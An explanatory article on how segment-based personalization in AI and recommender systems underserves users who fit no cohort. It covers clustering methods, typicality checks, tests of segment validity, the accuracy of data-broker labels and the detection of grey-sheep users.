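# What happens to users who fit no cohort when AI is personalized by segment

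## How personalization by segment works and how a person can fail to fit

Personalization by segment means sorting users into groups, called segments or cohorts, and treating everyone in a group alike. For each segment, a streaming site may keep one list of recommendations, a hospital one risk formula, and a chatbot one style of answering. The segment model is whatever the system serves to everyone in a segment, even if it consists only of settings or rules. The general model is fitted to all users together and is what the system would serve if it ignored segments.

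Most people in a well-made segment are similar enough for personalization by segment to work. Others lie between two segments, combine traits that rarely go together, or differ from everyone else. A user fits no segment if even the best segment model serves them worse than the general model does, or worse than a standard the builder has stated.

### Why systems group their users

A system could in principle keep a separate model for every person. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that imitates its users' writing styles, identifies two obstacles. Separate model weights for each user become expensive as the number of users grows, and many users have too little history to learn from. Grouping users eases both problems. If a thousand people have each written five short texts, a shared model has five thousand examples to learn from, and the operator pays for one model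 instead of a thousand.

A single model for everyone costs even less, but it has to average people's preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences fits an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 percent of people want direct answers and 40 percent want caveats, the pooled model learns to be direct, which suits the 40 percent badly. Gârbacea proposes modeling individuals instead. Between these two approaches, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, train one reward model per group to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Their evidence is thin. With 21 annotators in two groups, the group models picked the preferred answer 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent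 for a single model and 50 percent for guessing.

Privacy is a weaker reason to personalize by segment. An operator that stores only a group label holds less about each user than one that stores a full profile, but the system still has to read some information about a person to choose the label. The privacy gain that Song and colleagues describe comes from another part of their design, a small set of numbers for each user that can stay on the user's device.

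### From signals to segments

Personalization by segment has four steps: collect signals about users, form segments, fit a model to each segment, and assign new users to segments. Signals can be almost anything a system records, such as ratings, clicks, age or past messages. In the system of Song and colleagues, an encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) summarizes each user's past writing, so people who write alike get similar lists.

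K-means is a standard way to divide such a map. The builder chooses the number of segments, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each user to the segment with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its users, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The assignment is called hard because every user belongs to exactly one segment, however far they are from its centre.

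A mixture model treats the population as several clouds of points that may overlap. In the most familiar version, each cloud is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, densest at the centre and thinner further out. scikit-learn's documentation page *Gaussian mixture models* describes the method as a generalization of k-means that also takes account of the clouds' shape. Assignment is soft, meaning that each user gets a probability for each segment. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013) point out that the usual fitting procedure repeats the same two steps as k-means and differs only in the first, where it divides each user among the segments in fractions. This difference changes the segments themselves. They argue that k-means tends to find segments with less overlap, so a builder who relies on it may conclude that the segments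 are more distinct than the data warrant.

The fraction that a user receives for a segment is the membership probability. For two segments of equal size, A and B, the formula is:

probability of B = density of B / (density of A + density of B)

Density is how concentrated a segment's members are near the user's position. If the segments differ in size, each density is first multiplied by that segment's share of the population. The formula assumes that the user belongs to A or B and has no term for a user who belongs to neither.

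The next step is to fit a model to each segment. How much this improves on a general model, and so how much a user who fits no segment loses, depends on the measure. Song and colleagues gave each segment an adapter, a small add-on to a shared language model. On a headline-writing task, the adapter alone raised the word overlap with what users had actually written only from 0.146 to 0.148, but human judges who scored how personal the text was rated it 73 percent higher than the general model's.

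Dividing users also leaves each model with less data to learn from. In *Subjective Behaviors and Preferences in LLM*, Sundaresan, Chopra and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict which pages shoppers would open on their next visit to a website. One small model for all shoppers predicted 33.4 percent of the pages they opened. Two models of the same size, one for each of two k-means segments, predicted 34.7 percent, but six models predicted only 30.4 percent. Having less data per segment is a likely reason for the drop. A more elaborate method, which adjusted the segments during training, reached 38.5 percent, below the 42.4 percent that one larger general model reached.

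The same encoder processes a new user's data, and the system assigns the user to the nearest segment. Some systems, such as the algorithm that Shashidhar and colleagues present, instead assign a person to the group whose model best predicts the choices that person has already made.

### A worked example with two traits

Suppose a chatbot's users differ only in how long and how technical they like answers to be, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Half belong to segment A, centred on short and simple answers at (2,2), and half to segment B, centred on long and technical answers at (8,8). Each segment has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 on each scale. Each segment's model gives answers at that segment's centre, and the general model gives answers at the average of all users, (5,5).

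The loss is the squared distance between what a user wants and what the user gets. Someone at (3,9), who wants short but highly technical answers, is 5 points from B's centre in length and 1 point in technicality, so the loss under B is 25 + 1 = 26. Under the general model, the loss is 4 + 16 = 20.

| User (length, technicality) | Loss under A | Loss under B | Loss under the general model | Probability of B |
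|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8,8), typical of B | 72 | 0 | 18 | above 0.9999 |
| (5,5), medium on both | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2,8), short and technical | 36 | 36 | 18 | 0.5 |
| (3,9), short and very technical | 50 | 26 | 20 | above 0.9999 |

Segments cut the mean loss from 20 to 2, but the last three users in the table would all do better if the system ignored segments and used the general model. With the general model, the users at (2,8) and (3,9) would still get answers that are too long and not technical enough.

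In this example, the general model beats both segment models for every user whose two scores add up to more than 7 and less than 13. If the population consists of two clusters this compact, about 1.7 percent of users fall in that range. If the clusters have a spread of 2 instead, the share rises to 14 percent. Real populations often lack clusters this clear.

The same pattern appears in medical data. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compares two models that screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnea, one with sex and age group as inputs and one without. Including them lowered the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. But the error rate rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30, even though all of these patients were in the correct group.

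### Why a confident assignment can be a poor fit

The user at (3,9) shows how this happens. In a Gaussian cloud with a spread of 1, density is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the centre. For this user, that gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for B and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for A. Both are tiny because hardly anyone in either segment wants such answers. But the membership probability depends only on the ratio between them, and since the first is roughly 163,000 times the second, the probability of belonging to B is 0.999994. This means B is a far better guess than A, but it doesn't show that B describes the user well.

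A second number, typicality, is the share of a segment's members who are at least as far from its centre as the user is. For the user at (3,9) and segment B, it is about two in a million.

Biologists who classify bones use both membership probability and typicality. Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015), in *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls*, tested whether certain fossil skulls came from dogs or wolves. They note that membership probabilities sum to 1 and so force every skull into one of the two groups, so they left a skull undetermined unless its membership probability exceeded 0.90. They also computed each skull's typicality, and took a value of 0.05 or less to mean that the skull belonged to neither group, whatever its membership probability.

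The 0.90 threshold would help the chatbot little because it would flag only users whose two scores add up to between about 9.6 and 10.4. That range covers an eighth of the band where the general model is the better choice. The user at (3,9) would easily pass this threshold but fail the typicality test.

A real example comes from a murder victim whose headless torso a family found in an Idaho cave in 1979. *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case* (Michael, Blatt and colleagues, 2022) reports that anthropologists later entered his bone measurements into classification software, which compared them with four modern groups: white men, Black men, white women and Black women. The software placed him among white men with a membership probability of 0.919, but his typicality for that group was 0.01 or less. Genetic genealogy eventually identified him as Joseph Henry Loveless,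 who died in 1916. The label agreed with the other evidence, so it may well have been right, but he was a very unusual member of the group, perhaps partly because the reference groups were modern.

Some systems are trained to assign users to segments confidently. The more elaborate method of Sundaresan and colleagues includes a training term that pushes each browsing session towards a single segment with high probability. High probabilities from such a system partly reflect that term, so they are weaker evidence about the shoppers.

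### Different kinds of misfit

A between-segment user is about equally far from two or more segments. An outlier is far from every segment, even if one is clearly the nearest. The user at (3,9) is an outlier. The user at (5,5) is both, because the two segments are so compact that anyone halfway between them is far from each. If the spread were 3 instead of 1, more than a third of each segment's members would be at least as far from their centre as (5,5) is, and that user would be between segments but not an outlier.

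Ordinary membership probabilities blur the distinction between a point that lies between clusters and one that is far from all of them, but other methods can preserve it. *NN-EVCLUS* (Denœux, 2020) illustrates one such method with twelve points in two clusters. The method can assign part of the belief about a point to "either cluster" and part to "no cluster". For a point midway between the clusters, the largest share, 0.42, went to "either", and the rest split almost evenly. For a remote point, 0.97 went to "no cluster" and the remaining 0.03 to one cluster, so a formula that left out "no cluster" would have assigned the point to that cluster with complete confidence.

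An outlier may still be better off in the nearest segment than with the general model. For example, a user at (4,10) loses 20 under B and 26 under the general model. The definition of fitting no segment therefore also includes a stated standard. About 95 percent of B's members lose less than 6, and a builder who set the limit at 6 would count this user as fitting no segment.

The other kinds of misfit concern people for whom a good segment exists. A misassigned user is in the wrong one. Someone at (8,7) whom the chatbot has put in A has a loss of 61 and would have a loss of 1 in B, so the solution is to move them. Suriyakumar and colleagues apply two similar tests to whole groups. A group should do at least as well with its own predictions as with the general model's, and at least as well as with any other group's. A group that fails the first test is like a user who fits no segment, and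 one that fails the second is like a misassigned user.

A user may be typical of a segment, but the system may have too little data to identify which one. Suppose that each conversation measures a person's taste on each scale with an error whose standard deviation is 3 points. After one conversation, the chatbot would put a user whose true position is (8,8) into A about 8 times in 100. After nine conversations, the averaged measurement is three times as precise, and the mistake becomes extremely rare. More data would not help place the user at (5,5), who would still be equally likely to be put in either segment.

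A user can also fail to fit because their preferences have changed. Gârbacea points out that preferences shift as a novice gains expertise, and also with urgency and mood. If a user moves from (2,2) to (8,8) after 90 conversations, then ten conversations later the average over the whole history is only (2.6, 2.6), and the chatbot still serves A, at a loss of 72. The average would need another 80 conversations to reach the midpoint. The long history delays the correction, so this user has the opposite problem from the newcomer, whose history was too short.

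### What a misfit can cost

People who fit no segment well can be harmed in four ways. Much of the vocabulary for these harms comes from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature. Its categories mostly concern social groups, such as those defined by race, gender or disability, so the review's terms are being extended here to people who may share nothing except a poor fit. The mildest harm is worse service, which includes the extra work of getting a system to perform as well as it does for others. The review cites speakers who change the way they talk so that a voice assistant will understand them. A second harm is being treated as someone one is not, as when software assigns a non-binary person a gender without asking. Third, a wrong or ill-fitting segment can lead to a worse offer or worse treatment, such as a higher price, a missed job advertisement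 or a medical risk score that points to the wrong care. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) classes such losses of opportunity or money as allocative harms, and they can be serious even when the service seems to work. Finally, a person who fits badly may have to disclose more to be served properly, for instance by explaining to a chatbot why a request for short answers is not a sign of inexperience. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people who report something as sensitive as their HIV status should get more accurate predictions in return. If the predictions do not improve, these people have disclosed private information without benefit.

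## Testing whether the segments are real: lessons from market segmentation

The worked example above assumed that users form two compact groups. A builder with real data doesn't know whether this is true, and can't find out just by running a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which divides any data into as many segments as the builder asks for. Marketing researchers have argued about this problem for decades, and most of their checks work for any system that sorts its users into segments.

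### Segments in data that has none

In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) ran the k-means clustering algorithm on simulated people, so they knew whether the data contained real segments. Each dataset had 2,000 people with six scores apiece. In one dataset the scores were random, but the algorithm produced ten segments whose average profiles looked different enough to name and describe.

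One warning sign was a low silhouette coefficient, which compares each person's average distance to members of their own segment with their average distance to members of the nearest other segment. It approaches 1 when segments are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. The random data never scored above about 0.135, while a dataset with five real groups reached 0.82.

A harder case was a single cloud of data points, stretched because the six scores tended to rise and fall together. K-means split it in half at exactly the same place on every run, with a silhouette of about 0.26. Real data from 8,360 students, who had answered six questionnaires on anxiety and related worries, gave similar results. The two segments barely changed between runs, the silhouette was about 0.31, and one segment scored higher than the other on every questionnaire. Pinto and colleagues interpreted the segments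 as two parts of a continuous range of severity.

### Clustering resampled data

Rerunning the algorithm on the same people shows only whether the result depends on the starting point. *Evaluation of Structure and Reproducibility of Cluster Solutions Using the Bootstrap* (Dolnicar and Leisch, 2009) describes a stricter check that also varies the people. The analyst draws two samples from the original users, each as large as the original group. Sampling is with replacement, so some users appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The analyst clusters each sample separately, then assigns every original user to the nearest centre in each of the two solutions. Comparing the two assignments gives one measure of agreement, and the analyst repeats the process for 100 pairs of samples.

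The usual measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs of users. Suppose one run groups users 1, 2 and 3 together and users 4, 5 and 6 together, and another run moves user 3 to the second group. Six users make 15 pairs. Four pairs are together in both runs and six are apart in both, so the runs agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67 percent. Much of that agreement could be luck, and the adjusted index removes it:

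adjusted Rand index = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Here 4 is the number of pairs in the same group in both runs, 2.8 is the number expected by chance with groups of these sizes, and 6.5 is the average number of pairs that each run puts in the same group. A value of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average value between runs on Pinto and colleagues' random data was 0.33.

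A good overall score can hide individuals who keep changing segments. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a pilot study of theme-park visitors, includes a check that would find them. It clusters 1,000 random subsamples, each containing 80 percent of the visitors, and records how often any two visitors land in the same segment when both are in the subsample. A visitor who is grouped with different people from run to run has no stable segment. *Bootstrapping Cluster Analysis Solutions with the R Package ClusBoot* (Gardner-Lubbe, 2024) describes software that offers a similar analysis for any clustering algorithm. A solution that looks poor overall may still contain a segment worth keeping, so in later work Dolnicar and Leisch judge each segment separately.

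### Choosing the number of segments

Builders often compute an index such as the silhouette for several numbers of segments and choose the number with the best score, but the scores can be very close. *A Data-Mining Approach to Library User Segmentation* (2026) divides 180 library users into four segments, with a silhouette of 0.506, compared with 0.500 for three segments and 0.496 for two. The paper acknowledges that the advantage is small and keeps four segments partly because that solution isolates a group it describes as important, readers who are "loyal in spite of" something. This is a legitimate reason to choose four segments, but it is weak evidence that four kinds of reader exist. Dolnicar and Leisch recommend computing the index on every resample, which shows whether the same number of segments consistently scores best.

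The silhouette is also undefined for a single segment, so this comparison can never favour leaving the users undivided. To test that option, the builder has to check whether the real data divide more cleanly than artificial data without groups. The choice of artificial data affects the result. *The elbow statistic* (2026) tests several such methods on data without structure. One that assumes a single bell-shaped cloud did well when the data had that shape, but less well when the points were spread evenly.

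Comparing the segments' average scores, another common check, is close to worthless if those scores also formed the segments. If a single bell curve is cut in the middle, the averages of the two halves will differ by 1.6 standard deviations. With 1,000 people, an ordinary significance test would show overwhelming evidence of a difference, although only the cut separates the groups. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) presents a corrected test that compares the observed difference only with differences in hypothetical data that would have led to the same segments. A simpler option is to check something that played no part in the clustering, such as whether the segment models predict users' later choices better than the general model does. Better predictions would show that the segments are useful, but segments cut from a continuous range could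 also pass this check.

### Counting people without a clear segment

If the builder has used a mixture model, the membership probabilities show how many people sit between segments. Entropy turns each person's probabilities into one number. With two segments, where p and q are the probabilities of belonging to each, the formula is:

entropy = −(p × ln p + q × ln q)

Someone with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056. Entropy rises to 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.1, and to its maximum of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, at 0.5 and 0.5. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) treats a person's entropy as a measure of how confidently the model assigns that person.

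Software often reports a single figure for the whole population instead. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) describes a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where higher values mean clearer assignments. Suppose 90 of 100 users have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two segments, and the other 10 are exactly halfway. The rescaled figure is 0.83. It would also be 0.83 if all 100 users had probabilities of about 0.974 and 0.026, even though none of them would be hard to place. A builder therefore needs the distribution of users' probabilities as well as the single figure.

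Entropy also misses outliers such as the user at (3,9) in the worked example, whose entropy is only about 0.0001, so the builder still has to check typicality separately.

### Natural, reproducible and constructed segments

Dolnicar and Leisch distinguish three kinds of segments. Natural segments are dense groups with sparse space between them. Reproducible segments recur across samples because the data have some shape, even though no gaps divide people. Constructed segments are imposed by the analyst on data with no usable structure, and another sample would give different ones.

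Their examples use simulated phone buyers, plotted by how many features they want and how much they will pay. Two separate circles of buyers are natural segments. An ellipse running from bargain hunters to enthusiasts contains no groups, but k-means can split it into two, three or four segments fairly reliably. With five segments, the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between clusterings, drops by 0.18. For buyers spread evenly over a disc, the cuts can fall at any angle, so a four-segment solution depends on where the algorithm starts.

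Dolnicar and Leisch write that natural segments are rare in consumer data. They found none among 12,273 tourists in Austria who had reported which of 22 holiday activities they took part in. K-means gave stable results only for two segments, which merely separated people who tended to say yes to survey questions from people who tended to say no. A different algorithm produced five reasonably stable segments. Yet in a 2007 survey of 198 marketing managers, more than two thirds believed that clustering yields segments only if distinct groups exist.

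Segments that return across resamples are not necessarily natural groups. Dolnicar and Leisch conclude at one point that they can be assumed to be, but their own ellipse example contradicts this. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) is more careful, accepting its five segments of online learners because they are stable, without claiming that gaps divide them. The five segments returned almost perfectly under resampling, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.984. A finer division into eight still reached 0.938, although the four styles within the largest group were poorly separated, with a silhouette of about 0.2. As the title indicates, the segments also reflect engagement rather than mastery, so they would be a poor basis for deciding how difficult a learner's exercises should be.

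Whether segments are natural or cut from a continuous range matters most to people near a boundary. Few people are near a boundary between natural segments, but a boundary that cuts a continuous range in half runs through its most crowded part. If a single bell curve is cut at its centre, about 20 percent of people lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the cut. Two people on opposite sides of it may want almost the same thing and get different treatment, and a small change in method can move either of them into the other segment. In *An Analytical Multiple Criteria Framework for Temporal and Dynamic Business-to-Business Customer Segmentation* (2026), combining one clustering with a second moved 167 of 3,458 business customers, about 5 percent, into a neighbouring segment, although nothing about those customers had changed.

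### The case for constructed segments

A marketer can reply that segments don't need to be real if they are profitable. Dolnicar and Leisch roughly agree. They think even constructed segments are probably better than treating the whole market alike, provided managers know the market could have been divided in many other ways.

On average this is often right. Suppose the chatbot's users now differ only in how long they like answers to be, and their preferences form a single bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2, so there are no groups. K-means with two segments splits the users at 5 and puts the centres at about 3.4 and 6.6. The mean loss, measured as before, falls from 4 under the general model to 1.45.

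Users who want a length between 4.2 and 5.8 are closer to 5 than to either segment's centre, so all of them would be better off with the general model. They make up 31 percent of the population. For a user at exactly 5, segmenting raises the loss from 0 to about 2.5. The mean still improves because people at the two ends gain far more than people in the middle lose, but an average can't show who gains and who loses.

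A third segment, centred at 5, would remove the problem here. The mean loss would fall to 0.76, and nobody would do worse than under the general model. So the number of segments can determine who fits none of them, even when the users stay the same. This calculation assumes that each segment has enough data to learn its centre accurately. With real data, adding segments eventually makes the models worse, as it did for the shoppers in the previous section.

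### How often bought segments describe people correctly

A sound segment does little good if the system puts the wrong people in it. Advertisers often buy these assignments from data brokers, companies that collect browsing records and sell labels such as "male, 25 to 34" or "interested in travel". The best-known test of these labels, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), examined more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers.

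Most of the tests matched survey panel members, who had reported their own traits, to browser cookies that brokers had labelled in late 2016. The hit rate is the share of people with a given label who really have the trait. The table compares the average hit rate across brokers with the trait's estimated share of the population, which is roughly the hit rate from picking people at random.

| Label | Average hit rate | Share of population |
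|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The interest labels look much more accurate than the gender labels, but their definitions were generous. Anyone who played, watched or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sports. The benchmarks are also rough. The travel benchmark is the share of Australians with a passport, and the fitness benchmark is the share who exercise enough to benefit their health. The gender result has a similar weakness, since a panel with fewer men than women would lower the hit rate for "male" whatever the brokers did. But a skewed panel can't easily explain why brokers' hit rates for that label ranged from 25.7 to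 62.7 percent. Hit rates were lower in households with children (37.2 percent) than in those without (51.4 percent), probably because several people shared a device.

Labels were more accurate when used as part of a full advertising campaign. Six ad-buying platforms each had to show an advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54, and could choose their own data and websites. On average, 59 percent of the advertisements reached such men, more than twice the 26.5 percent expected by chance. However, targeting raised the price of cheap banner advertisements by 151 percent, more than the 123 percent gain in accuracy.

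Rarer traits were no easier to identify. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, surveyed 1,249 Americans whom five brokers had labelled as making IT purchasing decisions. Depending on the broker, 9.4 to 18.2 percent had any such responsibility, compared with 16 percent of 600 people reached without targeting. At least half of the people in every purchased segment said they were not employed. The errors arose partly because brokers attached real people's profiles to other people's browsers. A better set of segments would not help people misassigned in this way.

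In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 data brokers. According to a summary by co-author Sapiezynski (2024), better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. A builder who checks only people with labels will therefore miss many of the people for whom the data are worst.

More recent audits suggest that the problem persists, although they measure different things. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) examines the links advertisers use to apply a household's label to its television. Truthset compared six data providers' records with those of two internet providers and a television service. Links between an internet address and a home address were right 13 percent of the time on average, and 18 percent for the best provider.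 In early 2026, Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* reported another Truthset finding, an average error rate of 55 percent across 25 demographic categories. That rate is hard to interpret without the base rates, because it would be worse than a coin toss for gender but fairly good for a choice among ten income brackets. Truthset marked the 2025 results as preliminary, and it has a commercial interest in finding errors because it sells data validation.

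### What to record before going on

Before looking for individual users who fit no segment, a builder should write down:

- the signals and algorithm, every number of segments tried, and how much each index varied across resamples;
- how reliably each segment returned, as well as the score for the whole solution;
- whether the segments are natural, reproducible or constructed and, if constructed, why the boundaries are where they are;
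- the share of users whose highest membership probability falls below a stated level and, separately, the share who are untypical of every segment;
- the share of users whom the general model serves better than their own segment's model, next to the average gain;
- for bought or inferred labels, the hit rate against people's own answers, the base rate in the same population, and the share of people with no label.

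## Finding the users who fit no segment and measuring their loss in recommender systems

The checks so far apply to whole segments. Finding individuals who fit no segment is a separate task, and researchers on recommender systems have worked on it since at least 1999. They use the term "grey sheep" for users whose tastes agree with no group of other users.

### Why collaborative filtering fails grey sheep

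Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar taste. The simplest form looks for each person's neighbours, the users whose past ratings are most similar to theirs, so each person gets their own small segment. The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one person likes what the other dislikes.

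A common formula for the prediction is:

predicted rating = person's average rating + (sum of similarity × deviation) / (sum of similarities)

The deviation is a neighbour's rating of the film minus that neighbour's average rating. Suppose a user whose average rating is 3.5 stars has two neighbours, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. The first rated a film one star above their own average, and the second rated it half a star below. The formula adds (0.9 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.4 to the user's average, so the system predicts 3.9 stars.

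A grey sheep's two best neighbours might have similarities of only 0.15 and 0.10. The formula then adds (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.25, which is again 0.4, so the system predicts the same 3.9 stars. Dividing by the sum of the similarities hides that the neighbours are poor matches, much as membership probabilities hide a user's distance from every segment.

Matrix factorization, a newer and usually more accurate form, describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers called latent factors. It predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers to minimize the total squared error over all ratings. Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017), in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?*, point out that grey sheep are too few to affect this total much. A model can therefore fit them badly and still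 score well overall.

### Methods for finding grey sheep

The most direct method measures how far each user is from the nearest cluster centre. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett (2011), in *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems*, cluster users with a variant of k-means and flag anyone whose correlation with every centre falls below a threshold. They tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the remaining users the lowest error. The flagged users are therefore those whose removal most reduces the average error for everyone else, and they may not be the users a different model would help most.

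Dividing users into many small clusters can also make a person with odd tastes look closer to a group than they are. In one dataset, 943 users were divided into 140 clusters, or fewer than seven users per cluster on average. In a cluster of seven, a user's own ratings make up about a seventh of the centre and pull it towards them. A builder can avoid this by calculating the centre without a user's ratings before measuring that user's distance from it.

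Another method measures how similar a user is to every other user. Most people closely resemble at least a few others, whereas a grey sheep's similarity scores bunch together at low values. The builder can summarize each user's scores in a few statistics and give these to an outlier detector, a program that looks for unusual points in any kind of data.

*Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems* (Zheng, 2025) compares 12 such detectors on film ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo!Movie. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around a user and around that user's nearest neighbours. An angle-based detector uses the fact that everyone else lies in roughly the same direction from a point far outside a crowd. A histogram-based detector checks how rare a user's value is on each trait separately. It would miss the chatbot user at (2,8)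 in the worked example, because short answers and technical answers are both popular and only the combination is rare.

Zheng also tested three ways of describing a user: similarity statistics based on ratings, similarity statistics based on latent factors, and the latent factors themselves. Using the latent factors themselves consistently flagged more users as grey sheep. That is an advantage only if the extra users really are grey sheep, which is hard to check. Boualaoui, Zellou and Ajallouda (2026) note in *GTMedoids* that no public benchmark exists for this problem.

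Their own method clusters only users who already look unusual. It first works out whether most people liked or disliked each film, then keeps as candidates the users who agree with the majority less often than average. It sorts these candidates into clusters, each centred on a real user. When it compares two candidates, it gives more weight to a disagreement about a film that many people liked or many people disliked.

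Each cluster gets a score, which is high if the cluster is large and tight and zero if it contains only one user. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of about 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25. The cut-off is the average weight plus a tolerance, which is the gap between the largest and smallest weights divided by the number of clusters. In this example, the cut-off is 0.33 + 0.07 = 0.40. The second and third clusters have weights below it, so all their users count as grey sheep.

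Because the cut-off is the average weight, at least one cluster always falls below it unless all the weights are equal. GTMedoids will therefore label some users as grey sheep in almost any population, just as k-means produces segments from any data.

### Newcomers and inconsistent users

A recommender can also fail people with ordinary tastes, such as newcomers who have rated few items (cold-start users). Boualaoui and colleagues warn that outlier detectors can mistake them for grey sheep. Gras and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping everyone with fewer than 20 ratings, about 11 percent of the users in their MovieLens data. The grey sheep they then found had rated 103 films on average, fewer than the overall average of 159 but far more than a newcomer would have rated.

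Inconsistent users might give the same film four stars one week and two the next, whereas grey sheep are unusual only in comparison with other people. A builder can tell them apart by asking users to rate some items again, since grey sheep will mostly repeat their earlier answers. A different model may help grey sheep, but no model can predict the random variation in an inconsistent user's ratings.

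### How the definition sets the count

Published estimates of the share of users who are unusual range from about 2 percent to half, mostly because the definitions differ. Some studies look at popularity instead of distance. *Support the underground* (Kowald, Muellner and colleagues, 2021) studies users of the music service Last.fm whose listening has little in common with the whole user base's. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2026) calls a user niche if the average popularity of the items they choose is below the median for all users.

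| Study | Data | Who counts as unusual | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett | MovieLens, 943 users | correlation below 0.1 with every cluster centre | 1.9% (18) |
| Boualaoui and colleagues | the same 943 users | members of low-weight clusters | 12.8% (121) |
| Gras and colleagues | MovieLens, 123,053 users | the most unusual ratings | 6% |
| Kowald and colleagues | Last.fm, 12,814 users | least overlap with popular taste | 16.2% (2,074) |
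| Liu and colleagues | check-ins, business reviews and book reviews | below-median item popularity | 50% |

In the last three rows, the rule largely fixes the share in advance. Gras and colleagues set their cut-off at 6 percent. Kowald and colleagues set theirs at a point that 15.9 percent of people fall below in any bell curve. A median cut-off puts half of any population below it. A builder can't learn from these shares how many users need help.

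Users with niche tastes do not always get worse recommendations. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a user's choices hidden from the system that appear among its top 20 recommendations. On Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, a standard model called LightGCN had a recall of 20.1 percent for niche users and 18.1 percent for all users. On book reviews, its recall was lower for niche users, at 3.15 percent compared with 3.49 percent for all users.

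The comparison group also affects who looks unusual. Bauer and Schedl (2019), in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, analysed about 53,000 Last.fm users in 47 countries and found that how people listened to the most popular artists differed substantially between countries. A person who plays only their own country's favourites may therefore look unusual on a global measure.

### Why most flags can be wrong

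A fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the users it is meant to find are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 5 percent fit no segment. Its detector catches 80 percent of these misfits and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It will correctly flag 40,000 of the 50,000 misfits, but also 95,000 of the other 950,000 users. Only about 30 percent of the flags are right, and the detector misses the other 10,000 misfits.

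If misfits made up only 1 percent of users, the same detector would produce 8,000 correct flags and 99,000 wrong ones. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more misfits. With 5 percent misfits, if a detector caught all of them but also flagged 10 percent of other users, only 34 percent of its flags would be correct. If it caught 80 percent of misfits and flagged only 2 percent of other users, 68 percent of its flags would be correct.

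A second check can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 32,000 misfits and 9,500 other users will fail both checks, so 77 percent of the users still flagged will be misfits. However, the system will then miss 18,000 misfits. Two checks based on the same ratings will probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A test run while the person is using the system could supply evidence that is more independent.

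To estimate these error rates, a builder needs to know which users really are misfits. The builder can test this by taking a random sample of flagged and unflagged users, hiding some of their ratings, and checking whether the best segment model or the general model predicts the hidden ratings better. Without unflagged users in the sample, the builder can't estimate how many misfits the detector misses. The sample should also favour people with long histories, since a handful of hidden ratings is weak evidence about any one user.

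### How much worse the predictions are

Most studies compare grey sheep with other users of the same model. A large gap means that the system serves grey sheep worse than it serves others, but it doesn't show that a different model would serve them better. Some of the gap may come from noise in their ratings.

Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. On MovieLens, which uses a five-point scale, the error was 0.791 for grey sheep and 0.774 for all users, a difference of 2.2 percent. This is weak evidence, because there were only 18 grey sheep and the reported spread around their error was 0.16, about nine times the difference. On FilmTrust, a film site with a ten-point scale, they classed 157 of 1,214 users as grey sheep. The error was 1.61 for grey sheep and 1.48 overall, a more convincing difference of 9 percent.

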